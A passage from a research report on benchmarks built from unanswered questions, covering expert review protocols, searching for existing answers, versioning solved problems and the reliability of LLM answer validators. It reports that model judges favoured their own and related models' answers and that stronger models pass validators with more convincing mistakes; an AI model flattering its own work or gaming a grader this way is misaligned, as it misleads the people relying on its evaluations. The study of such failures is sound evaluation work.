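AC1 = (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.91.

The reviewers' agreement looks almost random by kappa and excellent by the other measure. For a question review, kappa is closer to the truth. The two reviewers rejected nine questions between them but agreed on only one of those rejections, so if the purpose of the review is to catch bad questions, they were not doing it consistently. A builder should publish the whole table of verdicts so that readers can calculate any measure they like.

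The low kappa for the wireless questions reflects weak agreement among the reviewers, not just the way kappa is calculated. If all the reviewers were equally lenient, the published figures imply that each accepted about 69% of the questions, which gives an AC1 of only about 0.37.

### A review protocol

The protocol below uses two specialists per question and a written form. *ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) offers a good starting point for the form. Its four reviewers, mathematics PhD students paid $26 per review, checked problems taken from research papers and lists of open problems. They rated notation, terminology, assumptions, clarity of the goal and missing references separately. They also had to describe any concern or state that they had found none.

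Only 5 of the 138 reviews reported a defect that could mislead or block a specialist. However, the student reviewers chose questions they felt familiar enough with to review, and may have skipped the most confusing ones. It is better to assign questions by field and let reviewers return those outside their expertise.

1. **Train the reviewers.** Have everyone review the same 20 posts, discuss the differences and rewrite any unclear part of the form. Don't change the form after that.
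2. **Read blind.** Give two specialists the title, body, tags and site name, in a different random order for each person. Hide the votes, views, comments, model answers and the other reviewer's verdict. Each specialist restates the question in one sentence, writes what an accepted answer must contain, and gives separate verdicts on whether it is clear, answerable and checkable. They also describe any defect, estimate how hard the question is for experts, and say how confident they are.
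3. **Read again with the evidence.** Show the comments first and the model answers afterwards. Reviewers may change their verdicts, but must keep the originals and explain each change. The number of changes shows how much the model answers influenced them.
4. **Adjudicate.** Send every disagreement to a third specialist, who reads the post blind before seeing the other two forms. Treat different restatements as a disagreement even if both reviewers voted to accept.
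5. **Check some agreements too.** Two reviewers can share a mistake. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a review of software test cases that also set aside 10% of the otherwise unflagged agreed cases for further checking.
6. **Ask the asker.** If the reviewers can't tell what a post means, leave a comment that offers the possible readings without hinting at an answer. If the asker doesn't reply within a month, reject the post or treat a reworded version as a new question.
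7. **Publish the results.** Report the number of reviewers and their fields, the table of blind verdicts for each criterion, kappa, AC1, and how many questions the adjudicator rejected.

Contacting askers is realistic, at least for some posts. Nie and colleagues thank 24 askers by name for helping to verify answers to their own questions. They could have asked the same people about the wording of the questions before release.

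#### The cost in hours

The estimate below is for reviewing 500 posts. It assumes that reviewers disagree on 29% of them, as in the physics audit, and that one post in five needs a message to the asker.

| Task | Amount | Time each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind reading | 1,000 readings | 30 minutes | 500 |
| Second reading | 1,000 readings | 10 minutes | 167 |
| Adjudication | 143 disagreements and 36 agreed cases | 45 minutes | 134 |
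| Contact with askers | 100 posts | 15 minutes | 25 |
| **Total** | | | **826** |

If the review rejects a quarter of the posts, a builder needs about 667 to finish with 500, and the total rises to roughly 1,100 hours, plus training. At $26 per review, having two specialists review each post would cost about $35,000 before adjudication.

At four minutes per reading, as in Humanity's Last Exam, two readings of 500 posts would take 67 hours. Four minutes is enough to catch spam and obvious duplicates, but not to work out what would settle a question in algebraic geometry. If two specialists each spent an eight-hour day trying to solve every question, the work would take 8,000 hours. The protocol therefore collects experts' opinions of how hard a question is. A builder who wants to measure difficulty directly could run day-long attempts on only a small sample.

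Finding the right specialists may be harder than paying them. Ansari and colleagues had a large team of physicists but audited only 56 of the 70 challenges in one of their benchmarks because they lacked enough people and expertise. UQ covers 35 sites, and its 200 MathOverflow questions alone span many fields. If a builder can find only one qualified reader for a question, the dataset should label that question as reviewed once so that users can exclude it.

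## Checking that a question is open, before and after release

Two specialists can agree that a post is clear, hard and checkable without knowing that someone published the answer decades ago. Someone could also publish an answer after the builder releases the set. The builder therefore has to search for answers before release and keep searching afterwards.

### Where the missing answer may be

The first place to look for an existing solution is the comments, where Mondal and colleagues found working solutions to 5% of the unanswered posts they read. A solution may also be on another site, because askers sometimes post a question on two sites and an answer to one copy leaves the other unanswered. For example, the question about the quantum statistics of branes has a copy on PhysicsOverflow, which is outside the Stack Exchange network, so a reply there would not change the answer count on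 Physics Stack Exchange.

Answers in the literature are harder to find, because the asker may not know what specialists call the problem. The user who asked about the two-coloured plane called it a "kaleidoscopic coloring". Mathematicians study a closely related question, the Pompeiu problem, which concerns functions whose integral is zero over every congruent copy of a given shape. Searching only for the asker's phrase would miss that work.

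A question may also be open only because nobody has seriously tried to answer it, and a specialist might be able to answer it in an hour. Of the unanswered posts that Asaduzzaman and colleagues read, fewer than one in ten went unanswered mainly because they were difficult.

The post about a comic set on Europa passed every stage of UQ's filtering even though an answer already existed. Nie and colleagues identified the story only while analysing the finished dataset. To limit such cases, they favour posts with many views and votes, and they look for existing answers while checking the models' replies. The second check requires a model to have proposed an answer worth checking, so if no model finds the existing answer, the question stays in the set as unsolved.

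Nie and colleagues point out that an answer found elsewhere is still valuable to the asker, and the Europa post is a reasonable test of a model's ability to search. But found answers and new ones need separate totals, because a score that counts a rediscovered comic the same as a new theorem doesn't show how much new knowledge a model has produced.

### The Erdős problems in October 2025

On a site like erdosproblems.com, the label "open" means little more than that the maintainer doesn't know of a solution. The mathematician Thomas Bloom started the site in 2023 to list the problems that Paul Erdős had scattered across more than 1,000 papers, and to mark each one as open or solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom did so because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved.

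In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved 10 "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. The model had instead found existing solutions in the literature, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Finding the papers was still useful, because Bloom's site had missed them.

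The mistake happened again two months later. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers, and described it as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that he had "fallen for this twice" and asked the site's users to search the literature more thoroughly. When he and Price solved Problem 728 in early January, nobody could find an earlier solution.

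In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on a larger batch of 700 conjectures that Bloom's site had listed as open. Quanta Magazine reports that the team used Google's Gemini model to solve four of them and find forgotten solutions to nine more. Those nine are 1.3% of the 700 but 69% of the 13 that the team settled.

Questions wrongly labelled as open are common among a model's successes because an existing answer is usually easier to find than a new one. A small error rate in the labels can therefore cause a large error in the score. If 10 of UQ's 500 questions (2%) already had answers elsewhere, a model with web search might find all 10 and solve five others. Two-thirds of its 15 correct answers would be ones that already existed.

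### A search procedure

The steps below are ordered from least to most effort, and the builder can stop as soon as a person confirms an existing answer. At each step, the builder records the places searched, the search terms and the date.

1. **Read the comments and edits.** Follow every link, and check whether the asker later added a solution to the post itself.
2. **Check linked and copied posts.** Stack Exchange lists posts on the same site that link to the question. Open them, then search the web for the title and for one distinctive phrase, both in quotation marks. Check neighbouring sites by hand. For a MathOverflow post, these include Mathematics.
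3. **Follow citations.** Look up any paper that the post or its comments mention, then look through later papers that cite it. Also search for papers that cite the post. Adamczewski used this kind of search to measure the attention that number sequences had received. He searched the full text of papers in OpenAlex, a research database, for each sequence's web address and catalogue number. He limited searches for the bare number to four areas of mathematics, because other disciplines use similar codes.
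4. **Run a search agent.** Ask a model with web access to list the names that different fields use for the same idea, then to look for a published answer under each. Don't tell it that the question is open. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on problems it had been told were unsolved, and a search might suffer in the same way. Require a title, a link and the passage that contains the answer. A person must then open the source, because models often cite papers that don't exist, and UQ's answer validator failed to catch this.
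5. **Ask a specialist.** Choose someone who publishes on the topic. Ask whether they know an answer, or a more general theorem that implies one, and show them the agent's search terms and near misses.

A builder can also publish the list of candidate questions a month before release and invite corrections, which can come quickly. A reader of Bloom's site identified the 1977 paper within hours.

A failed search is only as convincing as the search was thorough, and the builder can measure that. One way is to mix in 50 unanswered posts whose answers the builder already knows to exist somewhere else, without telling the people who run the search. If they find a share *s* of those answers, and find answers to *k* of the real candidates, then

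answers missed ≈ *k*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

If the search finds 80% of the planted answers (*s* = 0.8) and finds answers to 24 of 500 candidates (*k* = 24), it has missed answers to about 6 of the remaining 476 questions, or 1.3%. The true figure is probably higher, because the builder could only plant answers that somebody had already found, and those are likely to be easier to find than the rest.

### How much open questions differ in difficulty

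Even if a search found every existing answer, the remaining questions would vary greatly in difficulty, as two benchmarks from Epoch AI illustrate. Both state conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, and a model must prove or disprove each one.

The first, *OEIS Open*, contains 492 conjectures about number sequences. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of them at $50 an attempt. In the second, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Bloom had chosen the conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%), and the other four models settled none.

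Three models took both tests.

| Model | OEIS Open | Budget per conjecture | FrontierMath Erdős, at $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26% of 492 | $50 | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% of a random 100 | $200 | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% of a random 100 | $200 | 0 of 68 |

A model that scores 0 out of 68 could still have a true success rate of up to about 4%. Even so, the last two models did roughly ten times better on the number sequences, with less money.

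#### Selection and prior attention

The two sets were assembled with different aims. For the OEIS set, Gemini was told to pick, from 2,649 open conjectures, 500 that were interesting but not famous and looked suitable for automated proof. Bloom wanted the most difficult and interesting problems on his site, and included one only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

The conjectures also differ in how much people had already worked on them. For 47% of the OEIS conjectures, the encyclopedia entry for the sequence has no links or references, and Zhi-Wei Sun alone proposed 37% of the OEIS set. Mathematicians have studied most of Bloom's 68 for decades. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were "obscure, forgotten by human mathematicians until the website popularised them", and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques.

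A problem is less likely to be easy if people have tried and failed to solve it. Suppose half the problems in a collection are easy, with a 50% chance of being solved by any serious attempt, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. After five independent attempts at each, only 3% of the easy problems are still open, compared with 95% of the hard ones, so easy problems make up about 3% of those that remain. A model will do far better on the original collection than on the remaining problems, even though both consist entirely of open problems.

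Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, an older system, attempted problems from both sources without Bloom's selection. It settled 44 of the 492 OEIS conjectures (9%) but only 9 of 353 statements of Erdős problems (2.5%), even though the Erdős attempts cost a few hundred dollars each. Those 353 were the ones that contributors had already written in Lean. Erdős problems therefore seem harder on average than the OEIS conjectures, and Bloom's selection probably widened the gap.

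Part of the gap may come from the work of translating proofs into Lean rather than from mathematical difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. The OEIS conjectures mostly involve integers and elementary operations, so they need less of this extra work. On the Erdős set, a model could find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean.

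The results also depend on how much the tester spends. On *OEIS Open*, a tenfold increase in spending raised the share of solved conjectures by about ten percentage points. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts on the 68 conjectures with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, and brought the number it had solved to five. This cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. For 56 of the other 63 conjectures, the model completed two to five attempts each, 172 in all, and solved none.

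The outcomes of repeated attempts also varied. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, at costs between $47 and $271, but proved two others in only one attempt out of three. One failure at a low budget is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve a question, and reports of failure should state how many attempts the model made and what they cost.

### Versions, and what to do with solved questions

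Nie and colleagues call UQ a "semi-live" dataset. They check whether a question has received an accepted answer on Stack Exchange or on UQ's own site, and if it has, they may replace it in a later version. They have over 7,000 posts in reserve that passed the question judge but missed the final cut. They suggest releasing a new version once 20% of the questions (100 of UQ's 500) are solved.

A version is a fixed list of questions, identified by a number and a release date. Researchers should report the version with every score, since scores from different years may otherwise be based on different questions.

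#### Removing them

Replacing solved questions keeps a test difficult, but it also removes the questions that distinguish the models. Suppose model A has solved 60 of UQ's 500 questions, model B has solved 40 others, and the maintainers replace all 100. Both models then score zero on the 400 old questions that remain, although A has done better. Their scores will differ only if one solves more of the new questions.

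A test separates models best when they solve a moderate share of its questions. UQ had little power to rank models at release because they solved so few of its questions. Replacing the questions once models solve 20% of them could therefore discard them just as they become informative. If the maintainers replace them, they should keep publishing results on the old version.

#### Keeping them

Epoch AI keeps solved problems in its Erdős benchmark. A published solution may enter the training data of later models, which can then repeat it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists every problem that anyone has solved, so that a tester can leave out those solved before a model's training data ends.

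A comparison of models should use only questions that are still open or were solved after the latest training cutoff among those models.

By 29 October 2026, AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures. No model that Epoch AI had tested by then had a cutoff later than June, so all 68 still counted. Once the comparison includes a model with a November cutoff, those 17 will drop out, leaving 51. GPT-6 Astra's score will fall from 2 out of 68 to 0 out of 51, because both conjectures it settled are among the 17. A comparison with the newest models therefore has the same drawback as removing solved questions, but older models can still be compared on the full set.

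The training-cutoff rule works only for models without web access. Epoch AI's models work offline, with a collection of papers dated up to 2022. A model that can search the web may find a solution posted the day before, or one of the candidate answers on UQ's site. Nie and colleagues may also post verified answers back to Stack Exchange, where site policy allows. Testers then have to block the pages with answers or count only questions still open on the day of the test.

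A model's failure on a problem is still informative after a solution is public. Epoch AI notes that a later model is presumably weaker at mathematics if it fails on a problem that an earlier one solved.

#### Recording the status of each question

The safest course is to keep every question in a public archive and give it a dated status.

| Status | When it applies | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
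| Open | The latest search found no answer | Counts for every model |
| Answered before release | The question was never open | Remove it from all scores, including old ones, and report it as a search task |
| Solved since release | Someone has confirmed a new answer | Counts only for models that could not have seen the answer |
| Partly solved | Someone has settled one part or one reading | Counts as unsolved unless the maintainers split it |
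| Void | An assumption in the question has turned out to be false | Stops counting from the date of the discovery |
| Faulty | The wording or the marking method doesn't work | Remove it from all scores and explain why |

Partial solutions are common. The nine Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus settled belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved. One of the other three asks about the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. The system settled the question for two of these meanings, but it is still open for a third. In another problem, the system settled two of the three parts.

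Faults can also appear after release. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from a different set of open mathematics problems because the programs that checked solutions would not have recognised correct ones reliably enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a sensible precaution for that set. When a program accepts a solution, Epoch AI records this on the problem's page but raises the model's headline score only after a mathematician confirms it.

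Maintainers should also check comments and unaccepted answers, since either may contain a solution. UQ's posts come from 35 sites and each API request covers only one site, so a program needs about 40 requests to download them all, well within the daily limit. Comparing each month's copy with the previous one would show every new answer, comment and edit.

### When an assumption fails

The Theoretical Computer Science question that assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) asks for a problem that no algorithm can solve in 2^o(*N*) time on inputs of *N* bits. It became void in October 2026, when OpenAI released a refutation of ETH.

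The obvious candidate, 3-SAT, doesn't qualify. ETH put the time needed for 3-SAT at 2^(*δn*) or more, for some *δ* > 0, where *n* is the number of variables in the formula. But the formula itself is longer than *n* bits. Naming one of *n* variables takes about log *n* bits, so a formula with a number of clauses proportional to *n* has a length of roughly

*N* ≈ *n* log *n*.

Measured in bits, the bound is then only about 2^(*δN*/log *N*), which grows more slowly than 2^(*cN*) for every *c* > 0. The asker needed a problem without this loss.

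Before October, an accepted answer had to name a problem and prove that a 2^o(*N*) algorithm for it would lead to a 2^o(*n*) algorithm for 3-SAT. Such a proof would still be valid, but it would no longer show that the problem is hard, because the fast algorithm for 3-SAT exists. A reply that only points out that ETH is false is now logically correct. Counting the question would therefore reward recent training data, because a model trained on text from November 2026 could give that reply, but text from a year earlier would provide no basis for it.

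An unconditional version still makes sense, but its difficulty depends on which problems are allowed.

- **Any problem that a computer can solve.** The time hierarchy theorem, a standard textbook result, guarantees that some problems can be solved in 4^*N* time but not in 2^*N* time. The question becomes an exercise.
- **Only problems in NP.** This version is far too hard for an ordinary test, because an answer would also settle whether P equals NP. The refutation of ETH doesn't answer it. Translating another NP problem into 3-SAT can make the input much longer, and a fast algorithm running on a much longer input may still take exponential time in the original length.

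The maintainers could also replace ETH with an assumption that nobody has refuted. Each of these versions counts as a new question under the earlier test for edits.

To catch other cases, maintainers can search the dataset for words such as "assuming" and "conditional on", and keep a list of the conjectures that each question depends on. They should check the list whenever someone proves or refutes a conjecture. In October 2026, for example, an OpenAI model proved that the Riemann zeta function and every Dirichlet *L*-function have no zeros with real part above 7/8. The result also rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that many theorems in number theory have to allow for. If a post asks whether a theorem holds without assuming that there are no Siegel zeros, the proof answers it, even if nobody involved has seen the post.

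### Mass solving in 2026

That proof was part of a release on 6 October 2026, in which OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open mathematical problems, all by an internal model. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math*, an analysis of the release by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), puts the number of problems attempted at about 4,000. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234, or 6% of those attempted) and solved special cases of another 27%.

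When Epoch AI announced its benchmark of 68 conjectures on 1 September, GPT-6 Astra had already solved five. The total reached 17 by the end of October, and Epoch AI credits OpenAI's release with many of them. An expert had chosen the conjectures for their difficulty, but 25% were solved two months after the announcement, which is past the 20% at which Nie and colleagues suggest a new version.

A similar loss might not have triggered UQ's rule. If a quarter of UQ's 308 questions from the two mathematics sites were solved, that would be 77 questions, or 15% of the whole set. A separate 20% limit for each subject would be exceeded in this case, and the maintainers could refresh the mathematics questions without changing those on history or science fiction. The rule also counts only confirmed solutions, so it will trigger late if reviewers can't keep up with the models.

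Maintainers shouldn't mark a question as solved on the day a solution appears. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that needed repairs. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean. For these, maintainers need only check that the formal statement means the same as their question. They should wait to mark the others as solved until a specialist has read the proof.

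Solutions are also arriving steadily from elsewhere. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined 32,944 mathematics preprints from 1 March to 20 August 2026. The share whose authors reported using AI for substantial mathematical work rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. Of the 717 entries for named open problems in these papers, a language model classified 510 as fully resolved, based on the authors' descriptions, with 329 conjectures proved and 181 disproved. That is about 21 a week, although some problems may appear in more than one paper. Combinatorics had the most entries, followed by number theory, so questions in those fields need checking most often.

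When a named problem is solved, a page or a community usually records the solution, but a new theorem can answer an unnamed MathOverflow question without citing it, so the maintainers have to compare new results with their questions by content. Checking 510 results against 308 mathematics questions would involve about 157,000 pairs. A text-similarity search could first pick the 20 closest questions for each result, which would reduce this to about 10,000 pairs. A language model could then check those, leaving perhaps a few dozen for a person.

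Mass solving also changes how people treat the remaining problems. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, but he told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying now that AI can solve them. If others do the same, people may have barely worked on a problem that stays open from 2026 to 2030. The years without a solution would then be weak evidence of how hard it is for experts, and maintainers would have to rely on documented attempts by models.

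### Fewer new posts

Maintainers who want to replace solved questions will find few new ones on Stack Exchange. Stack Overflow received about 207,000 new questions in March 2014 and 1,304 in July 2026, a fall of more than 99%. The Ethereum site has seen a similar decline, which suggests that specialist sites are affected too.

UQ's filters kept about one post in 6,000. At the July rate, Stack Overflow would gain about 15,600 questions in a year. Even if nobody answered any of them, they would yield only two or three questions for the test, and UQ's age rule would delay those by two years.

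For now, replacements will have to come from older posts, such as UQ's reserve of more than 7,000. Many of those missed the first version because they had fewer votes, which doesn't make them worse questions. But models may have seen them in training, and the older they get, the more likely it is that someone has answered them elsewhere, so they need a new search for answers before they enter a new version.

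A larger share of the few questions still posted to Stack Exchange may be hard, if people now take routine questions to a chatbot and post mainly when it fails. But UQ's rules would probably exclude many of these hard questions, because few posts on a site with so little traffic will reach the minimums for views and votes.

For recent posts, a builder could drop the rules on views and votes and instead pay for attempts by several models, on a fixed budget, and by a specialist, for an hour. Nie and colleagues plan to accept questions from the public and from sources other than Stack Exchange. Those questions won't have years of views and votes either, so they will need the same paid attempts.

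## Scoring answers when there is no answer key

When a model answers an open question with several pages of argument, somebody has to decide whether the argument is right. Nie and colleagues use an answer validator to reject most of the answers, and people then check as many of the accepted ones as they can.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but one multiplication confirms 83 × 97. Rejecting a wrong proof can be just as quick, since one false step is enough. For a UQ question about measures on metric spaces, OpenAI's o3 wrote a proof that relied on uniformly approximating any bounded continuous function by functions that vanish outside a compact set. The validator rejected the proof because the constant function 1 on the real line can't be approximated this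 way.

Confirming a correct proof takes longer, because the checker has to follow every step. Other answers are as hard to check as to find. If a model replies that nobody has published on a topic, for example, the checker has to repeat the search.

Nie and colleagues tested the idea on Humanity's Last Exam, which has an answer key. They removed the multiple-choice questions, drew 500 of the remaining text questions at random and had several models answer them. Each model then judged the other models' answers without seeing the key. o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly but judged about 65% of the other models' answers correctly. Accuracy at judging also rose faster than accuracy at answering from o3-mini to o3.

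The two percentages are not comparable, however, because guessing scores almost nothing on an open-ended question, while a coin toss scores 50% on a yes-or-no verdict. Rejecting every answer would have scored 87% in the sample that Nie and colleagues used to compare validators, because so few of the answers were right. A more informative measure is how much more often a checker accepts right answers than wrong ones.

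### The three-stage validator

UQ's main validator uses o3 throughout. A reply must pass three stages:

1. **Fit.** A model reads the reply alone and infers what question it answers. The validator compares this with the original question and checks that the reply covers the main point.
2. **Facts and logic.** The validator looks for false claims, wrong numbers and faulty reasoning. Its prompt says to lean towards accepting a statement when unsure.
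3. **Correctness and completeness.** The validator works out a full or partial solution of its own and compares the reply with it. The prompt says to reject partial answers, replies that only call the problem open, and anything less than 95% correct.

Each stage has three rounds, and the reply moves on only if all three verdicts are favourable, so it needs nine favourable verdicts in total. The paper describes the rounds in one place as separate calls and in another as repeated reflection. Its printed examples use repeated reflection: o3 gives a verdict and is then told to think twice about it. Rounds like these add little independent evidence, and in both examples o3 reached the same verdict three times.

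Weaker models tended to fail early. Many of GPT-4o's replies failed the first stage, while Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 often failed on facts and logic.

### Results on the exam

To compare validators, Nie and colleagues had five models each answer a different set of 100 exam questions. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages. The totals vary slightly because a few verdicts are missing.

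| Validator | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one simple request | 59 of 65 (90.8%) | 386 of 435 | 13.3% |
| o3, one simple request | 51 of 65 (78.5%) | 195 of 434 | 20.7% |
| o3, three stages, three rounds each | 22 of 64 (34.4%) | 49 of 432 | 31.0% |
| o3, three stages, five rounds each | 16 of 63 (25.4%) | 45 of 434 | 26.2% |
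| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 16 of 65 (24.6%) | 24 of 435 | 40.0% |

Claude's simple check accepted 91% of the right answers and 89% of the wrong ones, so its precision was no better than the 13% it would have had by accepting every answer.

The three-stage method raised Claude's accuracy from 21.6% to 73.2% because Claude rejected far more answers, most of which were wrong. But its precision with this method was only 20%, and its recall was 16%. Together with the 73.2% accuracy, these figures imply that about 18% of the answers in that run were right, so accepting answers at random would have given a precision of about 18%.

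Adding rounds did not reliably help o3. Going from three rounds to five removed four wrong answers but also six right ones. Requiring Gemini to agree halved the number of wrong answers accepted, but the gain in precision may be partly luck because so few answers were accepted. The 95% intervals for precision are about 21% to 43% for o3 alone and 26% to 55% for the pair.

Using more models does not always improve precision. When five models each used only the correctness prompt and all had to agree, precision was 25%, lower than with o3's three stages.

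#### Favouritism and rankings

When models judged answers using simple prompts, they overestimated how many were right, especially among their own answers and those of related models. Gemini was strongly biased toward its own answers, and OpenAI's o-series models overrated one another's. Claude overrated every model's answers. The three-stage o3 validator removed most of this bias.

Nie and colleagues also ranked the answering models with six validators of different strengths. Gemini, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each came first under at least one validator. Only the strongest validator produced the same order as the answer key.

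Small differences in the validator's error rates can change a ranking when few answers are right. Suppose model A answers 4% of questions correctly and model B 2%, and the validator accepts 34% of right answers from either. It also accepts 11% of A's wrong answers and 12% of B's, because B's are slightly more persuasive. A passes on 11.9% of questions and B on 12.4%, so the weaker model ranks first. Nie and colleagues therefore advise against building a leaderboard from validator results alone.

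### Errors in the exam's answer key

These figures depend on the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam being correct, but the review described earlier found faulty reference answers to 16 of 99 physics questions.

Errors in the answer key probably make the validator look worse than it is. Removing the questions that models answer correctly tends to leave those with wrong keys. When a later model answers one of these correctly and the validator accepts the answer, the acceptance counts as a mistake.

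Suppose the answer key is wrong for 16% of the 496 questions behind the o3 figures, or about 79, and that no model's answer matches a wrong key. Then all 64 answers marked right are on the other 417 questions, a rate of about 15%. The effect on the validator's figures depends on how often the models correctly answered the 79 questions with wrong keys.

| Really right on the 79 | Precision | Wrong answers accepted |
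|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 11.3% |
| 15%, as on the other questions | 37% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 51% | 8.9% |

The last two rows assume that the validator accepts about a third of these right answers, as it does elsewhere. The 16% comes from physics alone and may be too high or too low for the whole exam. Experts could reduce the uncertainty by re-marking the 49 accepted answers that the key counts as wrong and a sample of the rejected ones.

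The key also affects recall because it contains only final answers, while the validator's prompt requires correct reasoning as well. If a model reached the right number by a bad argument, rejecting the reply followed the prompt but still counted as a mistake.

### From exam questions to unsolved ones

The o3 validator accepted 34.4% of right answers and 11.3% of wrong ones, so it was about three times as likely to accept a right answer. Its acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about three:

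odds after acceptance = odds before × (34.4/11.3)

On the exam, 13% of answers were right, or odds of about 0.15 to 1. Acceptance raises the odds to 0.45 to 1, or a 31% chance that the answer is right. On harder questions, the odds before acceptance are lower.

| Share of all answers that are right | Precision, o3 | Precision, o3 and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 31% | 40% |
| 5% | 14% | 19% |
| 2% | 6% | 8% |

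If 2% of answers are right, about 16 of every 17 that o3 accepts are wrong. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, it would have to accept no more than 0.7% of wrong answers. Errors in the key make little difference here, since precision would still be only about 7% in the most favourable case above.

The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same on unsolved questions. Nie and colleagues looked for evidence of this on 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers, and found similar patterns of accuracy. But 30 questions are too few to reveal moderate differences, and the models may have seen those answers in training.

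The validator's error rates changed on UQ itself. Eight models answered all 500 questions, and the o3 validator accepted 193 of the 4,000 answers, or 4.8%. On the exam, it had accepted 11.3% of wrong answers. That rate can't apply to UQ as a whole, because it is more than twice the rate at which the validator accepted UQ answers of any kind.

It may still be about right for the strongest models. The validator accepted none of GPT-4o's replies but 15% of those by o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computing power on each question. People checked 46 of o3-pro's accepted replies and found only four correct. If the other accepted replies are similar, the validator accepted about 14% of o3-pro's wrong answers. A model can therefore get a higher pass rate by writing more convincing mistakes.

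### What people found

By 22 September 2025, the validator had accepted at least one reply to 144 UQ questions. People had checked replies to 91 of these questions and found correct answers to 10 (11%).

Nie and colleagues warn that this sample is biased towards wrong answers, because they are easier to identify than right ones. A reviewer can reject an answer after finding one false step, but may spend days checking a correct proof and still be unsure. Because 53 of the 144 questions are unchecked, the number for which the validator accepted a right answer could be anywhere from 10 (7%) to 63 (44%).

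The same data give a rough estimate of how many replies were right. Reviewers checked 106 accepted replies to the 91 questions and found 11 right. At that rate, about 20 of all 193 accepted replies were right. If the validator accepted only 34% of right answers here too, about 58 of the models' 4,000 replies were right, or 1.5%. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more, because it relies on a biased sample and a recall figure from a different test. To improve it, reviewers would also have to check some of the 3,807 rejected replies.

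In a smaller trial that included answers the validator had rejected, reviewers marked four models' answers to 25 UQ questions and agreed with the validator on 98 of the 100. Only one answer was correct, and the validator accepted it along with two wrong ones. Rejecting every answer would have given higher agreement, at 99%.

People also make mistakes when they accept an answer. A Physics site user asked how hot a planet would get in a close orbit around a black hole, where gravity shifts the faint background radiation of space to higher energies. In one formula, o4-mini's reply multiplied the radiation's temperature by the gravitational shift, but later it used only the fourth root of that factor, an error the asker had also made in the original post. The asker said the reply looked great, and UQ counts the question as solved.

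### Five disputed verdicts

Many disagreements over marking come from unclear wording in the question. The UQ paper includes reviewers' comments on eight accepted replies, and five of them show this especially clearly.

A user of the Mathematics site already knew the value of a double integral that gives a Chern number, a whole number that describes how a geometric object twists, but wanted to evaluate it directly, without differential geometry. They said that rewriting the integral as a solid angle made the problem easy, but that they preferred "more standard techniques". o3-pro used essentially that rewriting, treated the integral as the flux of a field through a surface, and got the known value. The reviewer, a co-author of the UQ paper, called the reply correct but borderline, because the asker might have wanted something more elementary. Since the value was already known, the verdict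 depends on whether o3-pro's method counts as evaluating the integral "directly".

**The chain of "hyper" algebraic numbers.** Another user of Mathematics started with the rational numbers and built a chain of larger sets. Each new set contains every real solution *x* of an equation

*a*₁*x*^*e*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*x*^*e*ₙ = 0

whose coefficients and exponents come from the previous set. The main question was whether the chain keeps growing forever. o3-pro proved that the second step adds new numbers, and said that the rest was open but would follow from Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials. The asker called this "on the mark", and UQ counts it as a borderline solution, although the main question is still unanswered.

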